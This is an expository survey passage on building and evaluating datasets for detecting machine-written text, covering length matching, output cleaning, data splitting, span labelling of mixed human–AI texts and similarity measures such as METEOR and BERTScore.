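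RAIDAR, an earlier detector, has a model rewrite each text and measures how much the text changes, since models tend to change machine text less. Training it on the varied prompts raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.730 to 0.757 when Gemini did the rewriting and from 0.789 to 0.797 when Llama did. A detector that learns directly from the wording might gain more or less.

### Restyling a text that a model has written

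A corpus builder may have a model restyle a machine text to change its tone or suit a different reader. For LLMTrace, Tolstykh and colleagues restyle texts from their other pipelines, so a restyled text might have begun as a long human post that a model summarised. They usually set no target length, because the request concerns only the style. All the restyled texts are labelled "ai".

A detector trained only on models' first drafts learns how models write by default. Many users ask for changes before they use a text, so adding restyled examples gives the detector some training on revised text.

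Wu and colleagues' design, unlike LLMTrace, also allows a comparison between revised human drafts and revised machine drafts. They polished, expanded and condensed 144,000 human texts and 144,000 machine texts, which gave 864,000 revised versions. The same model made the same kinds of revision to both halves, so only the origin of the draft differs. A revised text is labelled "refined" if a person wrote the draft and "LLM-generated" if a model did.

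A three-class detector therefore has to infer who wrote the draft from the final text alone. This may be feasible after light polishing, because much of the draft is still there. But if the model has greatly expanded a short human note in its own style, the result may look almost the same as an expanded machine note. The labels would still accurately record how the texts were produced, but the texts might contain too little evidence for any detector to recover the labels.

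MixSet treats some texts of this kind differently. For its "Humanize" category, models altered machine-written texts to look more human-written, and people then reviewed and modified the results. Zhang and colleagues class these as mixed texts. LLMTrace would label the version before the human review as "ai", so anyone combining the two corpora would need to decide how much human editing is enough to change a label.

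### Choosing the human text for comparison

Corpus builders also have to decide which human text to pair with each machine text. For polishing, the original is the natural choice because the two versions differ only in the model's edits, but the choice is harder for summaries.

The 24-word summary of the library letter is shorter than the letter, avoids "I" and leaves out the joke about the sign. A human summary would probably do the same. A detector trained on many pairs of human texts and their machine summaries could therefore learn to recognise summaries rather than AI text, and do badly on both human summaries and long machine texts.

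The alternative is to compare the model's summary with a human summary of the same letter. Both texts are then short and impersonal, and they differ in which facts they include and how they word them. CUDRT took this approach with news articles that already had human summaries. It counted the words in each human summary and asked the model for one of about the same length.

A human summary can still introduce its own shortcut. *HC3 Plus* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) paired ChatGPT's summaries of news articles with the human summaries that came with them, and ChatGPT's translations with human translations. A detector trained mostly on answers to questions caught 99% of ChatGPT's answers but only 42% of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Training a detector of the same type on data that included summaries and translations raised accuracy on English summaries from 58% to 99%.

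That detector may have learned to recognise newspaper style as well as ChatGPT's. One human summary in the corpus begins "More than 100 schools renamed in honor of students killed", without the "have been" that a full sentence needs. If ChatGPT mostly wrote complete sentences, headline grammar would be a good sign of a human author in this corpus, but much less useful for identifying a student's summary of a book chapter. The problem is worse in some of the Chinese data, where the human "summary" is the article's title. Using human summaries from several kinds of writer would make headline grammar a weaker clue.

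The same training worked much less well on translations. Accuracy rose only from 58% to 71% on English translations and fell slightly, from 63% to 61%, on Chinese ones. Su and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's translations resembled human translations much more closely than its summaries and paraphrases resembled human ones. Competent translators of the same sentence have little room to differ, so closely matched human and machine texts can give a detector little to learn from.

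Su and colleagues had no human-written paraphrases, and compared ChatGPT's rewordings of questions with the original questions. Some of the originals were carelessly written, such as "when was the world of coca cola built", which has no capitals or question mark. If ChatGPT tidied such questions as it reworded them, a detector could do well by looking for capital letters. To rule that out, a corpus builder could have people reword the same questions, or correct the capitals and punctuation in the originals before training.

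Tolstykh and colleagues pair texts by theme but match the distribution of lengths across the whole corpus instead of within each pair. A short summary can be paired with a long text, because short human texts elsewhere in the corpus keep the detector from treating shortness as a sign of machine writing. But too few of those human texts may be summaries, so the detector could still treat a summary's impersonal tone as such a sign.

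Expansion raises the same question, except that the output is longer than the source. If the builder pairs the 300-word library essay with the 60-word letter it was expanded from, a detector can tell them apart by length and by the essay's general remarks about literacy. A fairer comparison would be a 300-word piece about a library closing early, written by a person who preferably also had few facts to work with. Few such texts are already paired with a short source, so the builder would have to search for them or pay people to write them.

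## Controlling length and cleaning the texts

Models often write more or less than a prompt asks for, and they add greetings, headings and notes that don't belong in an essay. A detector can learn to use these differences as shortcuts. Corpus builders therefore set a target length in the prompt, count the words in the output, and clean the text before they label it.

### Matching lengths across the corpus or within each pair

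Tolstykh and colleagues balance length in LLMTrace before generating any machine text. They divide word counts into ranges and draw human texts evenly from each range. They then set a target length in their prompts for creating, summarising and expanding texts, so the machine texts should spread over the ranges as the human texts do. Even sampling helps because some lengths are much more common than others in natural collections. Most online reviews are short, for instance, so a random sample might include too few long ones to train a detector on. However, the corpus then no longer has the mix of lengths found on a review site where a detector might be used.

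Emi and Spero's mirror prompts instead match each AI text's length to that of its human counterpart. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) does the same, measuring length in characters. A detector judges one text at a time, so length helps it only if texts of a given length are more often machine-written than human. Either method works if both classes end up with the same spread of lengths, and fails if the models consistently overshoot the target length.

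CUDRT's builders also matched the length of rewritten texts to the originals, but they set condensed texts at 80% to 90% of the original length, which makes length a clue to whether a text is human. Suppose the originals are spread evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 words, the limits that *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* gives for news articles, and every condensed version is 85% as long. The condensed texts then run from 850 to 1,700 words, so any text under 1,000 words is machine-written and any text over 1,700 is human. With equal numbers of each, a program could label 65% of the texts correctly from length alone. The builder could prevent this by adding human texts of 850 to 1,000 words and thinning out the longest ones.

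A blunter solution is to cut every text to the same length, as Laubrock did by keeping only the first 25 words of each chat message. This removes length as a clue, but the builder has to drop any text shorter than the cut, and the detector isn't trained on long ones. The cut text can also contain clues to its original length. The first 100 words contain nearly the whole argument of a 110-word letter, but probably just the introduction of a long essay.

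### How closely models follow a length request

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of exact lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese. These are the average misses, in either direction, as a share of the target:

| Model | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
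| GPT-4o | 20% | 19% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 15% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 29% | 24% | 48% |

When asked to write 128 words, GPT-4o missed by about 26 words on average. Models tended to write too much when the target was short and too little when it was long. In a corpus, this would bunch the AI texts in the middle of the length range and leave the shortest and longest texts mostly human.

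Of the 26 models, 19 did worst at summarising. But the texts they summarised were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, and most models did worse as the input grew, so summaries of a short post may come closer to the target length.

Builders also have to count the words themselves. When Zhang and colleagues asked models how long their own texts were, GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the number in the instruction even when it had written a different amount. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small open models misjudged the length of their output more as it grew longer. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated words better than tokens and kept to word limits better than token limits. That may be a reason to set English length targets in words rather than in characters, which Xia and colleagues used.

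The wording of a length request also affects how closely models follow it. In *BeLLMan* (2025), models summarised 100 research papers at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words, and larger models generally came closer to the target. For Gemma 3, the only model tested with several wordings, "exactly N words" worked best. Prompts that ask for "around N words" may therefore produce less accurate lengths.

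Models can write to an exact length if the prompt makes them count. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) had models print a countdown number before every word, then removed the numbers. GPT-4.1 produced exactly the requested number of words in 1.9% of free texts with a plain request and in 94.2% with the countdown. However, on a set of more varied instructions, the countdown lowered the judged quality of its answers by almost a full point. The method is also a poor choice for producing detector training data, because hardly anyone asks a model to write this way and the resulting prose may have unusual patterns.

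The most recent figures come from Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*. They requested passages of 300 or 600 words from GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which missed the requested length by 7.5% to 11.9% on average. These figures understate the error of a single request, because a program rejected texts that were too long or too short and asked again, taking about two attempts per passage. None of these measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better, but a corpus with a wide variety of generators will still include smaller and older models.

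### When the model returns 240 words

A model might return 240 words when the source text has 180 and the prompt asks for 150 to 200. One such text does no harm, but if the model routinely writes a third too much, its texts will be scarce in the 150–200 word range and too common above it.

If a text falls outside the length range, the builder can generate it again. If each attempt has a 40% chance of landing in the range, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time, and the builder still has to decide what to do with the other 22%. When a model tends to write too much, regenerating also favours its shortest versions, which may differ in style from what it usually writes. If the error is consistent, it is better to change the requested length. Zhou and colleagues found in trial runs that passages came back too short, so they asked for up to 40% more words than they wanted.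 A model that writes a third too much could be asked for 135 words in the hope of getting 180.

Discarding an overlong machine text is easier than correcting its length, but the corpus then loses the subjects that prompt long replies and much of the output of the generators that follow length instructions worst. If the builder drops the machine text but keeps the human text it was based on, some subjects will appear only in human texts. Dropping both avoids this but loses a usable human text.

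Truncating a 240-word machine text to 200 words keeps it in the corpus, paired with its 180-word human text, but removes the last 40 words, which may well include the conclusion. If the human texts all have endings and many machine texts stop short, a detector can learn that unfinished texts are machine-written. It would then miss complete machine essays and wrongly flag human extracts. Cutting both texts to 150 words treats them more equally, although it keeps 83% of the human text and only 63% of the machine one.

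The builder can also count the text at its actual length of 240 words, since the overall spread of lengths is what matters. The builder generates more texts than needed, then selects from each length range until the human and machine classes have the same proportions. This keeps more of the model's natural output than the other solutions.

### Summaries and expansions

Summaries and expansions can't match the length of their sources, so the builder has to balance the lengths of human and machine texts across the whole corpus, as in LLMTrace. For example, if a model expands a 60-word human letter to 300 words and summarises a 300-word human essay in 60, the human and machine texts each include one text of 60 words and one of 300. A detector that used only length would then do no better than chance.

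The builder needs to balance length within each genre as well as overall. If the machine-written letters are long and the machine-written essays are short, while the human texts follow the opposite pattern, a detector could classify every text correctly from genre and length alone. Including some long human letters and short human essays prevents this. Restyled texts need checking too, because a text restyled without a target length stays about as long as its draft and repeats any error in the draft's length.

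Differences in length also distort some measures of resemblance, such as edit distance, which rises when one text is much longer than the other.

### Cleaning

Here is an invented reply to a request for a three-star review of about 54 words:

```
Sure! Here is a three-star review of Hartley's Cycles:

**Great brakes, slow service**

Hartley's Cycles repaired my brakes well, but the job took far longer than promised. The staff were friendly, though they could have communicated better. It's a decent shop if you're not in a hurry.

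[Your name]

Note: This review is about 54 words long.
```

The whole reply has 58 words, so it would pass a length check, but the review itself has only 35. Builders should therefore measure length after cleaning the text.

**Opening phrases.** Emi and Spero tell the model to leave out titles and word counts, and then filter the output. For their benchmark, they delete the first paragraph if it starts with a phrase such as "Sure", "Here is a" or "I'm happy to help". This rule would also delete a genuine opening paragraph that began "Here is a photograph of my grandmother". Xia and colleagues remove more kinds of leftover text, including placeholders in square brackets, sentences beginning "Note:" and any reasoning printed before the answer.

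**Refusals.** Tolstykh and colleagues filter out common refusal phrases, such as "As a language model". Some refusals contain no such phrase, so Emi and Spero reject any generated text under 50 words because it is usually a refusal. If applied after cleaning, that rule would also remove the bicycle review, which is short but not a refusal. Unless the builder also removes human texts under 50 words, the detector can learn that any text this short is human.

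Refusals can also affect the choice of generators. Emi and Spero left Claude out of their original 2024 benchmark, partly because it refused so many requests, but they tested Claude 3 that July.

**Markdown.** Models often mark headings and lists with hashes, asterisks and dashes. Human texts from plain-text collections rarely contain these, and detectors trained on generic machine text have relied on such formatting. Tolstykh and colleagues strip Markdown from all their texts. However, removing the symbols from a bulleted list can leave a row of fragments without full stops, which a detector could also use as a clue, so it is safer to ask the model for continuous prose.

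**Odd characters.** Emi and Spero convert unusual characters to plain equivalents, standardise spaces and quotation marks, and delete emojis. Otherwise, a detector could learn that curly quotation marks indicate one class, when they may only show which program saved the file. Anyone who uses the detector has to clean texts in the same way, or it will receive characters that were not in its training data.

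**Duplicates.** Popular texts often appear several times in web collections, which gives them too much weight. Removing exact copies is easy, but it would have missed the faulty CUDRT samples that repeated the human text with "123" at the end. Comparing each machine text with its source would have found them.

Minimum text lengths vary widely. Tolstykh and colleagues drop only texts under five words, so short social media posts can be included. Xia and colleagues require human news articles and abstracts to have at least 1,000 characters, and reviews at least 350. A high minimum makes detection easier and leaves the detector untested on short texts.

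Cleaning human and machine texts differently can reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. Xia and colleagues describe removing bullet points and section titles from their machine texts but do not list this step for the human ones. If a few human reviews kept their bullet points, bullet points would become a sign of human authorship.

Even thorough cleaning doesn't make a corpus hard to classify. Xia and colleagues' detectors were almost perfect on cleaned texts from the same source, generator and type of prompt as their training data. Differences in length may still explain some of this accuracy, since the prompts asked only for "around" the right number of characters.

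### Keeping a source and its counterparts together

As in LLMTrace, a source text and everything made from it should go into the same split. Otherwise, the test set includes subjects, names and sometimes whole sentences from the detector's labelled training data.

Random splitting makes this leak almost certain. Suppose each source text has four machine counterparts, and the builder randomly assigns 70% of all texts to training, about the share in LLMTrace. The chance that none of the four texts related to a given test text is in the training set is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. In Xia and colleagues' corpus, each human text has 42 counterparts, one for every combination of seven models and six kinds of prompt.

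The leak can raise or lower the score. If three machine versions of the bicycle review are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, a detector that has memorised that "Hartley's Cycles" signals machine text will classify the fourth correctly without learning anything about writing. If only the human original is in the training set, the detector may take the name as a sign of a human author and misclassify the machine version. When each source has many machine versions, the first case is more likely, so scores will usually be too high.

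Each group has to include every text derived from the same source, so a human post, a model's summary of it and a restyled version of that summary all belong together. CUDRT uses one core set of articles for several operations. Someone who trains a detector on polished articles and tests it on expanded ones therefore has to use different articles for each, or the test will measure the detector's memory of the articles as well as its transfer between operations. Removing duplicates before splitting also matters, because no shared record links two copies of an article, so grouping misses them.

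### Detection at different lengths

Tolstykh and colleagues also broke down their detectors' results by length. The recall at 1% false positives of the larger single-language detectors was:

| Length | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 100 to 400 words | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Over 400 words | 0.978 | 0.971 |

In English, the detector missed 5.0% of machine texts under 100 words and 0.9% of those between 100 and 400, as expected, since shorter texts contain less evidence. Social media posts and other short-form texts were harder still, with recall of 0.943 in English and 0.872 in Russian.

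The drop above 400 words is harder to explain. The detector reads at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, so it may ignore the end of a long text. But this limit wouldn't affect texts of 500 words. The longest texts may also come from different genres or operations, and the results by length do not separate those effects from the effect of length itself.

The figures also don't show whether balancing lengths helped. Testing that would require two detectors trained on the same sources, one with matched lengths and one without, and a test set of texts whose lengths are unrelated to authorship. Such experiments seem to be scarce. The training settings for LLMTrace's detectors complicate the question further by randomly varying passage length from 100 to 1,024 tokens, which may itself discourage a detector from relying on length. One of the detectors tested on CUDRT uses a similar technique,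 which deletes random sentences from the training texts to produce shorter versions.

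## Building mixed texts and marking the machine-written parts

Many people write most of a document themselves and use a model for a paragraph or two. Researchers who build corpora with the machine-written parts marked rarely observe people writing. Most insert machine text into human text, or pay people to replace parts of a machine text with their own writing, so that they can tell where each part begins and ends.

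Tolstykh and colleagues made about 27,700 mixed texts for LLMTrace through gap-filling, continuation and manual editing. These make up roughly a third of its texts with span labels.

### Gap-filling, continuation and manual editing

In gap-filling, a program removes randomly chosen sentences from a human text and a model writes replacements that should fit the surrounding text. Here is an invented example:

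> We got to the campsite after dark. The pegs were still in the garage at home. My brother tied the tent to the car.

If the program hides the middle sentence, the model might write "We struggled to pitch the tent in the fading light." The replacement is fluent, but the light can't be fading after dark, and there is no longer any reason to tie the tent to the car. A detector could learn to spot such mismatches instead of machine wording. Tolstykh and colleagues gave this task only to GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because they considered it too complex for weaker models.

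Continuation gives each text a single machine-written span, at the end. It drew on the corpus's whole range of generators, including small open models.

Manual editing instead starts with machine texts. Paid editors replaced parts of them, with instructions to disrupt the predictable patterns of machine writing. In some texts they kept only the model's introduction or conclusion. In others they wrote or changed every second sentence, or inserted phrases of at least five words into the model's paragraphs. This is expensive, so it produced fewer texts than the automatic methods.

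The editors also introduced typos. In one machine-written abstract, the edited final sentence contains "out affroach", presumably meant as "our approach". A detector could use such typos to find the human parts, but they would be little help with spellchecked text.

### Computing the span labels

For a gap-filled or continued text, the program inserts the model's words itself and knows where they start and end. Edited texts need a comparison between the final version and the machine original. Suppose the model wrote:

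> The museum opens at nine. Visitors can explore the gardens until dusk.

An editor replaces "gardens" with a five-word phrase:

> The museum opens at nine. Visitors can explore the shop, which sells mostly pencils, until dusk.

The program looks for characters that survive from the original and records their positions in the final text. Positions start at 0, and a span ends at the position just after its last character.

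| Position | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 51 | The museum opens at nine. Visitors can explore the | Machine |
| 51 to 84 | shop, which sells mostly pencils, | Human |
| 84 to 96 | until dusk. | Machine |

The span labels for this text are therefore (0, 51) and (84, 96). The closing words started at position 58 in the original, but the editor's phrase is 26 characters longer than the word it replaced, so they now start at 84. The model wrote 63 of the 96 characters, including spaces, or about 66%.

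If an editor replaced "gardens" with "pencils", a program that only compared characters might label the e, n and s in "pencils" as machine-written, because both words contain those letters in the same order. Tolstykh and colleagues avoid this by having editors put separator marks around their own passages. Characters count as machine-written only if they remain from the original and lie outside the marks. The team describes the marks as a convenience and the labels as fully automatic, but if an editor placed an opening mark too early, some of the model's words would be labelled as human.

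The five-word minimum for inserted phrases also avoids the question of how to label very small edits. If the editor had changed only "dusk" to "six", a strict comparison would label "six" as human and the full stop after it as a one-character machine-written span, which a detector would have to find to get a perfect score. Ignoring such small changes would make the labels tidier, but it would label the closing time as machine-written when that might be the only fact in the text that the person supplied.

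The labels don't record deletions. If the editor cuts "until dusk", every remaining character comes from the model, so the whole text counts as machine-written. If the editor instead rewrites the model's sentence in entirely new words, the sentence counts as human even though the idea was the model's. The labels record where the wording came from, which may not be what a teacher wants to know.

A detector would struggle to find a single changed word even if builders agreed on how to label it. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, give each token a score for how machine-like it is, then average it with its neighbours' scores because individual scores are very noisy. For each token, they use the widest window whose result still agrees with those from narrower windows. Averaging helps because people and models usually write several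 words in a row, but it would probably hide one human word in a machine sentence. Lu and colleagues also point out that detectors that judge whole sentences cannot place a boundary inside one.

### Paraphrasing passages in several rounds

The models in LLMTrace's mixed texts write new sentences. When a model rewords a person's paragraph, its version usually keeps some of the person's words, and builders need another way to label it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HACo-Det*, built a corpus of this kind from 11,200 human texts, split equally between news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The texts average 3,934 words, and a program mixes each one as follows:

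1. Split the text into sentences and choose a random starting point in the first half.
2. Take 10 to 15 sentences from there and have a model paraphrase them, with the rest of the text as context.
3. Put the paraphrase in place of the original passage.
4. Choose a new starting point after that passage and repeat until too little text remains.

One of four models (Llama 3 8B, Mixtral, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini) paraphrases each text, in 4.25 rounds on average. Each round starts after the previous passage, so the model never paraphrases the same passage twice, although it would for a writer who kept asking for another version. Su and colleagues also discarded paraphrases shorter than the original, so a detector trained on the corpus gets no examples of paraphrasing that shortens a passage.

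They label the result word by word. A word in a paraphrase is labelled human if it also appeared in the original passage in the same tense, and machine-written otherwise. With passages of at least ten sentences, common words such as "the" and "of" would nearly always count as human, even in a sentence the model had completely restructured.

The effect on the labels is large. Su and colleagues report that random guessing had a precision of 0.302 for machine-written sentences but 0.122 for machine-written words. Random guessing's precision equals the share of items that carry the label, so about 30% of sentences but only 12% of words count as machine-written. Roughly six in ten words in the paraphrased passages must therefore have kept a human label.

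DeBERTa, a language model the team trained as a detector, reached an F1 of 0.966 on sentences and 0.831 on words, averaged over the human and machine classes. On machine-written words alone, its precision was 0.714 and recall 0.693. Detectors that rely on statistics such as word probability averaged 0.462 on words, barely above the 0.433 of random guessing.

DeBERTa also estimated the machine-written share of each document to within about two percentage points on average. However, an accurate overall percentage is weak evidence that a detector has found the right words. One of the statistical detectors was off by only 11 points, even though it ranked words no better than chance. A detector that flagged nothing would do about as well, because the true share is around 12%.

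### Turning a human text into a machine text

HACo-Det uses only paraphrasing and keeps only the final text. OpAI-Bench, from *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps each stage as a machine gradually edits a human text. It contains 279,794 versions of 15,722 student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. The main editing models are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

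A program first shuffles the sentences of a text into a fixed order. In each version, the model edits a larger share of that list. For an essay of 20 sentences, the schedule is:

| Version | Operation | Target share of sentences | Sentences edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | Polish | 15% | 3 |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% | 5 |
| 3 | Restyle | 40% | 8 |
| 4 | Compress | 50% | 10 |
| 5 | Expand | 60% | 12 |
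| 6 | Restyle | 75% | 15 |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% | 18 |
| 8 | Polish | 100% | 20 |

Each version starts from the one before, and the model edits the earlier sentences again along with the new ones, so a sentence that enters in version 1 goes through eight edits by the end. The prompts require the model to return exactly one sentence and add no new facts. An expanded sentence may be only 20% to 50% longer than the sentence it replaces.

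Bsharat and colleagues label every word of an edited sentence as machine-written, even if polishing added only a comma. Their labels therefore show exactly which sentences the model changed, but not how much it changed them.

For human text that a model has edited, *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) aligns the original with the edited version and marks each word as kept, substituted or inserted. Inserted words get the maximum label strength of 1. Substituted words get a strength between 0 and 1, which is lower when the new word is close in meaning to the old one. Deleted words get no label because they have no position in the final text.

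The opening of the invented library letter shows how much these rules differ. The writer's sentence was "The library on Mill Lane shuts at one on Saturdays now", and the polished version was "The library on Mill Lane now closes at one o'clock on Saturdays."

| Labelling rule | Machine-written words, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| OpAI-Bench | All 12 |
| HACo-Det | 2: "closes" and "o'clock" |
| MixDetect | 3: "now", "closes" and "o'clock" |

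The MixDetect label for "now" is odd because the writer also used that word. The alignment has to preserve word order, so a moved word probably counts as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. "Now" would then get the maximum strength, while "closes", which the model chose, would get a low one because it is similar to "shuts".

Bao and colleagues trained a detector on such labels, and it found edited words with an AUROC of 0.885. It was much worse at judging the strength of single substitutions, and its estimates correlated with the labels at only 0.38. These errors partly cancel out over a whole text, and the correlation for the total amount of editing was 0.86.

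In OpAI-Bench, detection can get worse and then recover as more of a text becomes machine-edited. Bsharat and colleagues asked three language models to label the sentences of each version. On student essays, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 for machine-edited sentences of 0.715 in version 3, 0.536 in version 4 and 0.709 in version 5. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also dipped in version 4. F1 for a class usually rises as the class becomes more common, so the growing share of machine-edited sentences probably doesn't explain the dip.

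In version 4, the model compresses sentences and the text is half human and half machine. To separate the two effects, Bsharat and colleagues varied the operation while keeping the share of edited sentences constant. Compressed sentences were generally harder to detect than paraphrased or expanded ones. When the model edited each version directly from the human original, the dip at version 4 was smaller but still there, so repeated editing explains only part of it. Compression is probably harder to detect because it mostly removes words and adds few new ones. The condensed library letter, for example, gained only three.

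### Scoring predicted spans

Unlike a yes-or-no detector, one that marks spans can be partly right, so researchers score it by dividing the length shared by the predicted and true spans by the total length the two cover together. Tolstykh and colleagues show a gap-filled story with a 95-character inserted sentence that begins "The stained-glass windows". The detector found all of it except "The" and the space after it, so the overlap is 91/95, or 0.96.

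If a detector marked the whole museum text as one span, its overlap with the first true span would be 51/96, or 0.53. That would count as correct if the required overlap is 0.5. The prediction can match only one true span, so the closing "until dusk." would count as missed.

Average precision also takes the detector's confidence into account. A program lists all predicted spans from most to least confident and notes the precision each time it reaches a correct one. Suppose a test set has two true spans and the detector's three predictions are right, wrong and right. The precision is 1 at the first correct span and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is

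(1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83

A true span that the detector misses adds 0 to the sum. The "mean" in mean average precision is usually an average over several kinds of object, but here machine-written spans are the only kind. A stricter version of the measure also averages the scores for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

The measure comes from research on finding objects in images, and so does the detector for LLMTrace. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *GigaCheck*. A language model turns the text into embeddings, and a second network starts with a fixed number of guesses, 45 in the LLMTrace experiments. It adjusts the centre and width of each guess and gives it a confidence score. These are the results for the two bilingual versions, one built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B and the other on mmBERT, which has 307 million parameters:

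| Texts | Mistral, overlap 0.5 | Mistral, 0.5 to 0.95 | mmBERT, overlap 0.5 | mmBERT, 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 0.838 | 0.660 | 0.826 | 0.654 |
| Continuation | 0.855 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.613 |
| Manual editing | 0.733 | 0.532 | 0.656 | 0.458 |
| Whole test set | 0.898 | 0.792 | 0.887 | 0.786 |

The score for the whole test set is higher than the score for any kind of mixed text because about two thirds of the test texts are entirely human or entirely machine-written, and these are evidently easier. The rows for the separate methods are therefore a better guide to performance on mixed documents.

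Manually edited machine text was the hardest for both detectors. Tolstykh and colleagues attribute this to human edits breaking up the statistical patterns of machine text. A lack of training examples may also have contributed, because the editors' machine texts came from the test set and the edited versions may have stayed there.

The larger detector did better on continuations than on gap-filling, but the smaller one did better on gap-filling, so neither kind of text was harder for both.

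### Long texts and rare generators

The larger detector found 84% of the machine-written spans in mixed texts of up to 200 words, but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. These figures are lenient, because any overlap between a prediction and a true span can count as finding it. Precision stayed high at every length, so on long documents the detector mostly missed machine-written spans rather than flagging the wrong passages.

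The 1,024-token limit used in training could explain much of this. If it also applied in testing, the detector would see no more than about 38% of a 2,000-word text and could not find spans in the rest. Cutting long documents into pieces would let a detector read everything, but Su and colleagues found that both of their trained detectors did better with longer pieces, which suggests that the surrounding text helps.

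Proprietary models, mainly from OpenAI and Google, wrote the machine parts of 4,539 of the 4,716 mixed test texts. The larger detector had an F1 of 0.83 on spans from these models, but 0.48 on spans from models with up to 8 billion parameters, such as an early Llama and the Russian ruGPT. Only 32 test texts had spans from these small models, and the training data contained few like them. The low score may therefore be due more to the detector's unfamiliarity with such text than to the models' size.

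Tolstykh and colleagues give the same reason for not reading too much into another pattern, in which newer generators seemed easier to locate.

### Spliced texts and real co-writing

Splicing is well suited to measuring what makes localisation difficult, because the builder knows every boundary and can change one thing at a time, such as the number of machine-written spans. In LLMTrace, F1 was between 0.85 and 0.89 for texts with one to five of these spans and fell to about 0.75 for texts with six or more. In the texts with six or more, the larger detector merged about 10% of the spans with a neighbour, so a teacher reading its output would see the sentence or two that a student wrote between them marked as machine-written.

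These corpora are a poor guide to where and how often people use a model, because programs made those choices. They hid random sentences in LLMTrace, picked random passages in HACo-Det and worked through a shuffled list in OpAI-Bench. A writer is more likely to ask for help with an introduction or a difficult paragraph. A detector's precision also depends on the real share of machine wording, which could be very different from the shares in these corpora.

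Writers also read what the model gives them. Someone who got the campsite sentence back would probably notice the fading light and change a word or two to remove the contradiction, but the five-word minimum excludes edits that small. Such edits are common in CoAuthor, a corpus of recorded writing sessions, and Tolstykh and colleagues call them noise that complicates evaluation. That complaint is fair if the goal is clean spans, but a detector used on co-written essays would have to handle these edits.

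LLMTrace's manually edited texts come closer to this, since people did change the model's output, but they were trying to break up its patterns, while a student is usually trying to improve an essay. Lu and colleagues tested their method on both spliced texts and CoAuthor, which is sensible for any detector meant for co-written documents.

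## Measurements of how closely the machine texts resemble the human ones

Training a detector is the most direct way to find out how hard a corpus is. Corpus builders also compare the machine texts with the human ones and cite a close resemblance as evidence that the two are hard to tell apart. Some measures compare each machine text with its source, while others score every text separately and then compare the machine scores with the human ones. A detector could use only the separate scores, because it judges one text at a time without seeing the source.

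### Shared words, meaning and edits

Tolstykh and colleagues compared the machine texts in LLMTrace with their sources on several measures. METEOR, which comes from research on machine translation, matches words between two texts. If P is the share of the machine text's words that have a match and R is the share of the human text's words that do, METEOR starts from

F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

so recall counts for much more than precision. It then lowers the score if the matches are scattered. With m matched words in c unbroken runs, the final score is F × (1 − ½ × (c ÷ m)³).

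In the invented library letter, the writer's "The library on Mill Lane shuts at one on Saturdays now" became "The library on Mill Lane now closes at one o'clock on Saturdays". Ten of the model's 12 words match ten of the writer's 11, in four runs of consecutive words, which gives a METEOR score of 0.87. The score would be higher if the program also matched synonyms, such as "closes" and "shuts".

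Another measure divides the number of different three-letter sequences that appear in both texts by the number that appear in at least one of them. "Library" and "libraries" share four of their eight different sequences, which gives 0.5.

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each token into an embedding that depends on its context. A program then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. The score is hard to interpret because texts with almost no wording in common still score far above 0. The Portuguese paragraphs that Quaremba and colleagues generated from titles alone had a BLEU of only 0.02 but a BERTScore of 0.86.

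Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Tolstykh and colleagues divide it by the length of the human text. These are their English averages:

| Operation | METEOR | Three-letter sequences | BERTScore | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0.396 | 0.307 | 0.746 | 2.1 |
| Summarise or simplify | 0.154 | 0.210 | 0.697 | 0.8 |
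| Expand | 0.309 | 0.171 | 0.688 | 5.5 |
| Restyle | 0.202 | 0.179 | 0.658 | 3.5 |

Much of the variation in edit distance comes from length. The distance can't be smaller than the difference in length between two texts or larger than the length of the longer one. An average of 5.5 for expansion therefore means the expanded texts were on average roughly 5.5 to 6.5 times as long as their sources. A text shorter than its source can't score above 1, however different its wording, so summaries have the best edit distance in the table even though they have the worst METEOR.

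METEOR also depends on length. A summary a fifth as long as its source has a recall of at most 0.2, so it can score no more than 0.22 even if it takes every word from the source. An expansion six times as long as its source could score up to 0.67. The gap between 0.154 and 0.309 is therefore weak evidence of which operation stays closer to the writer's wording.

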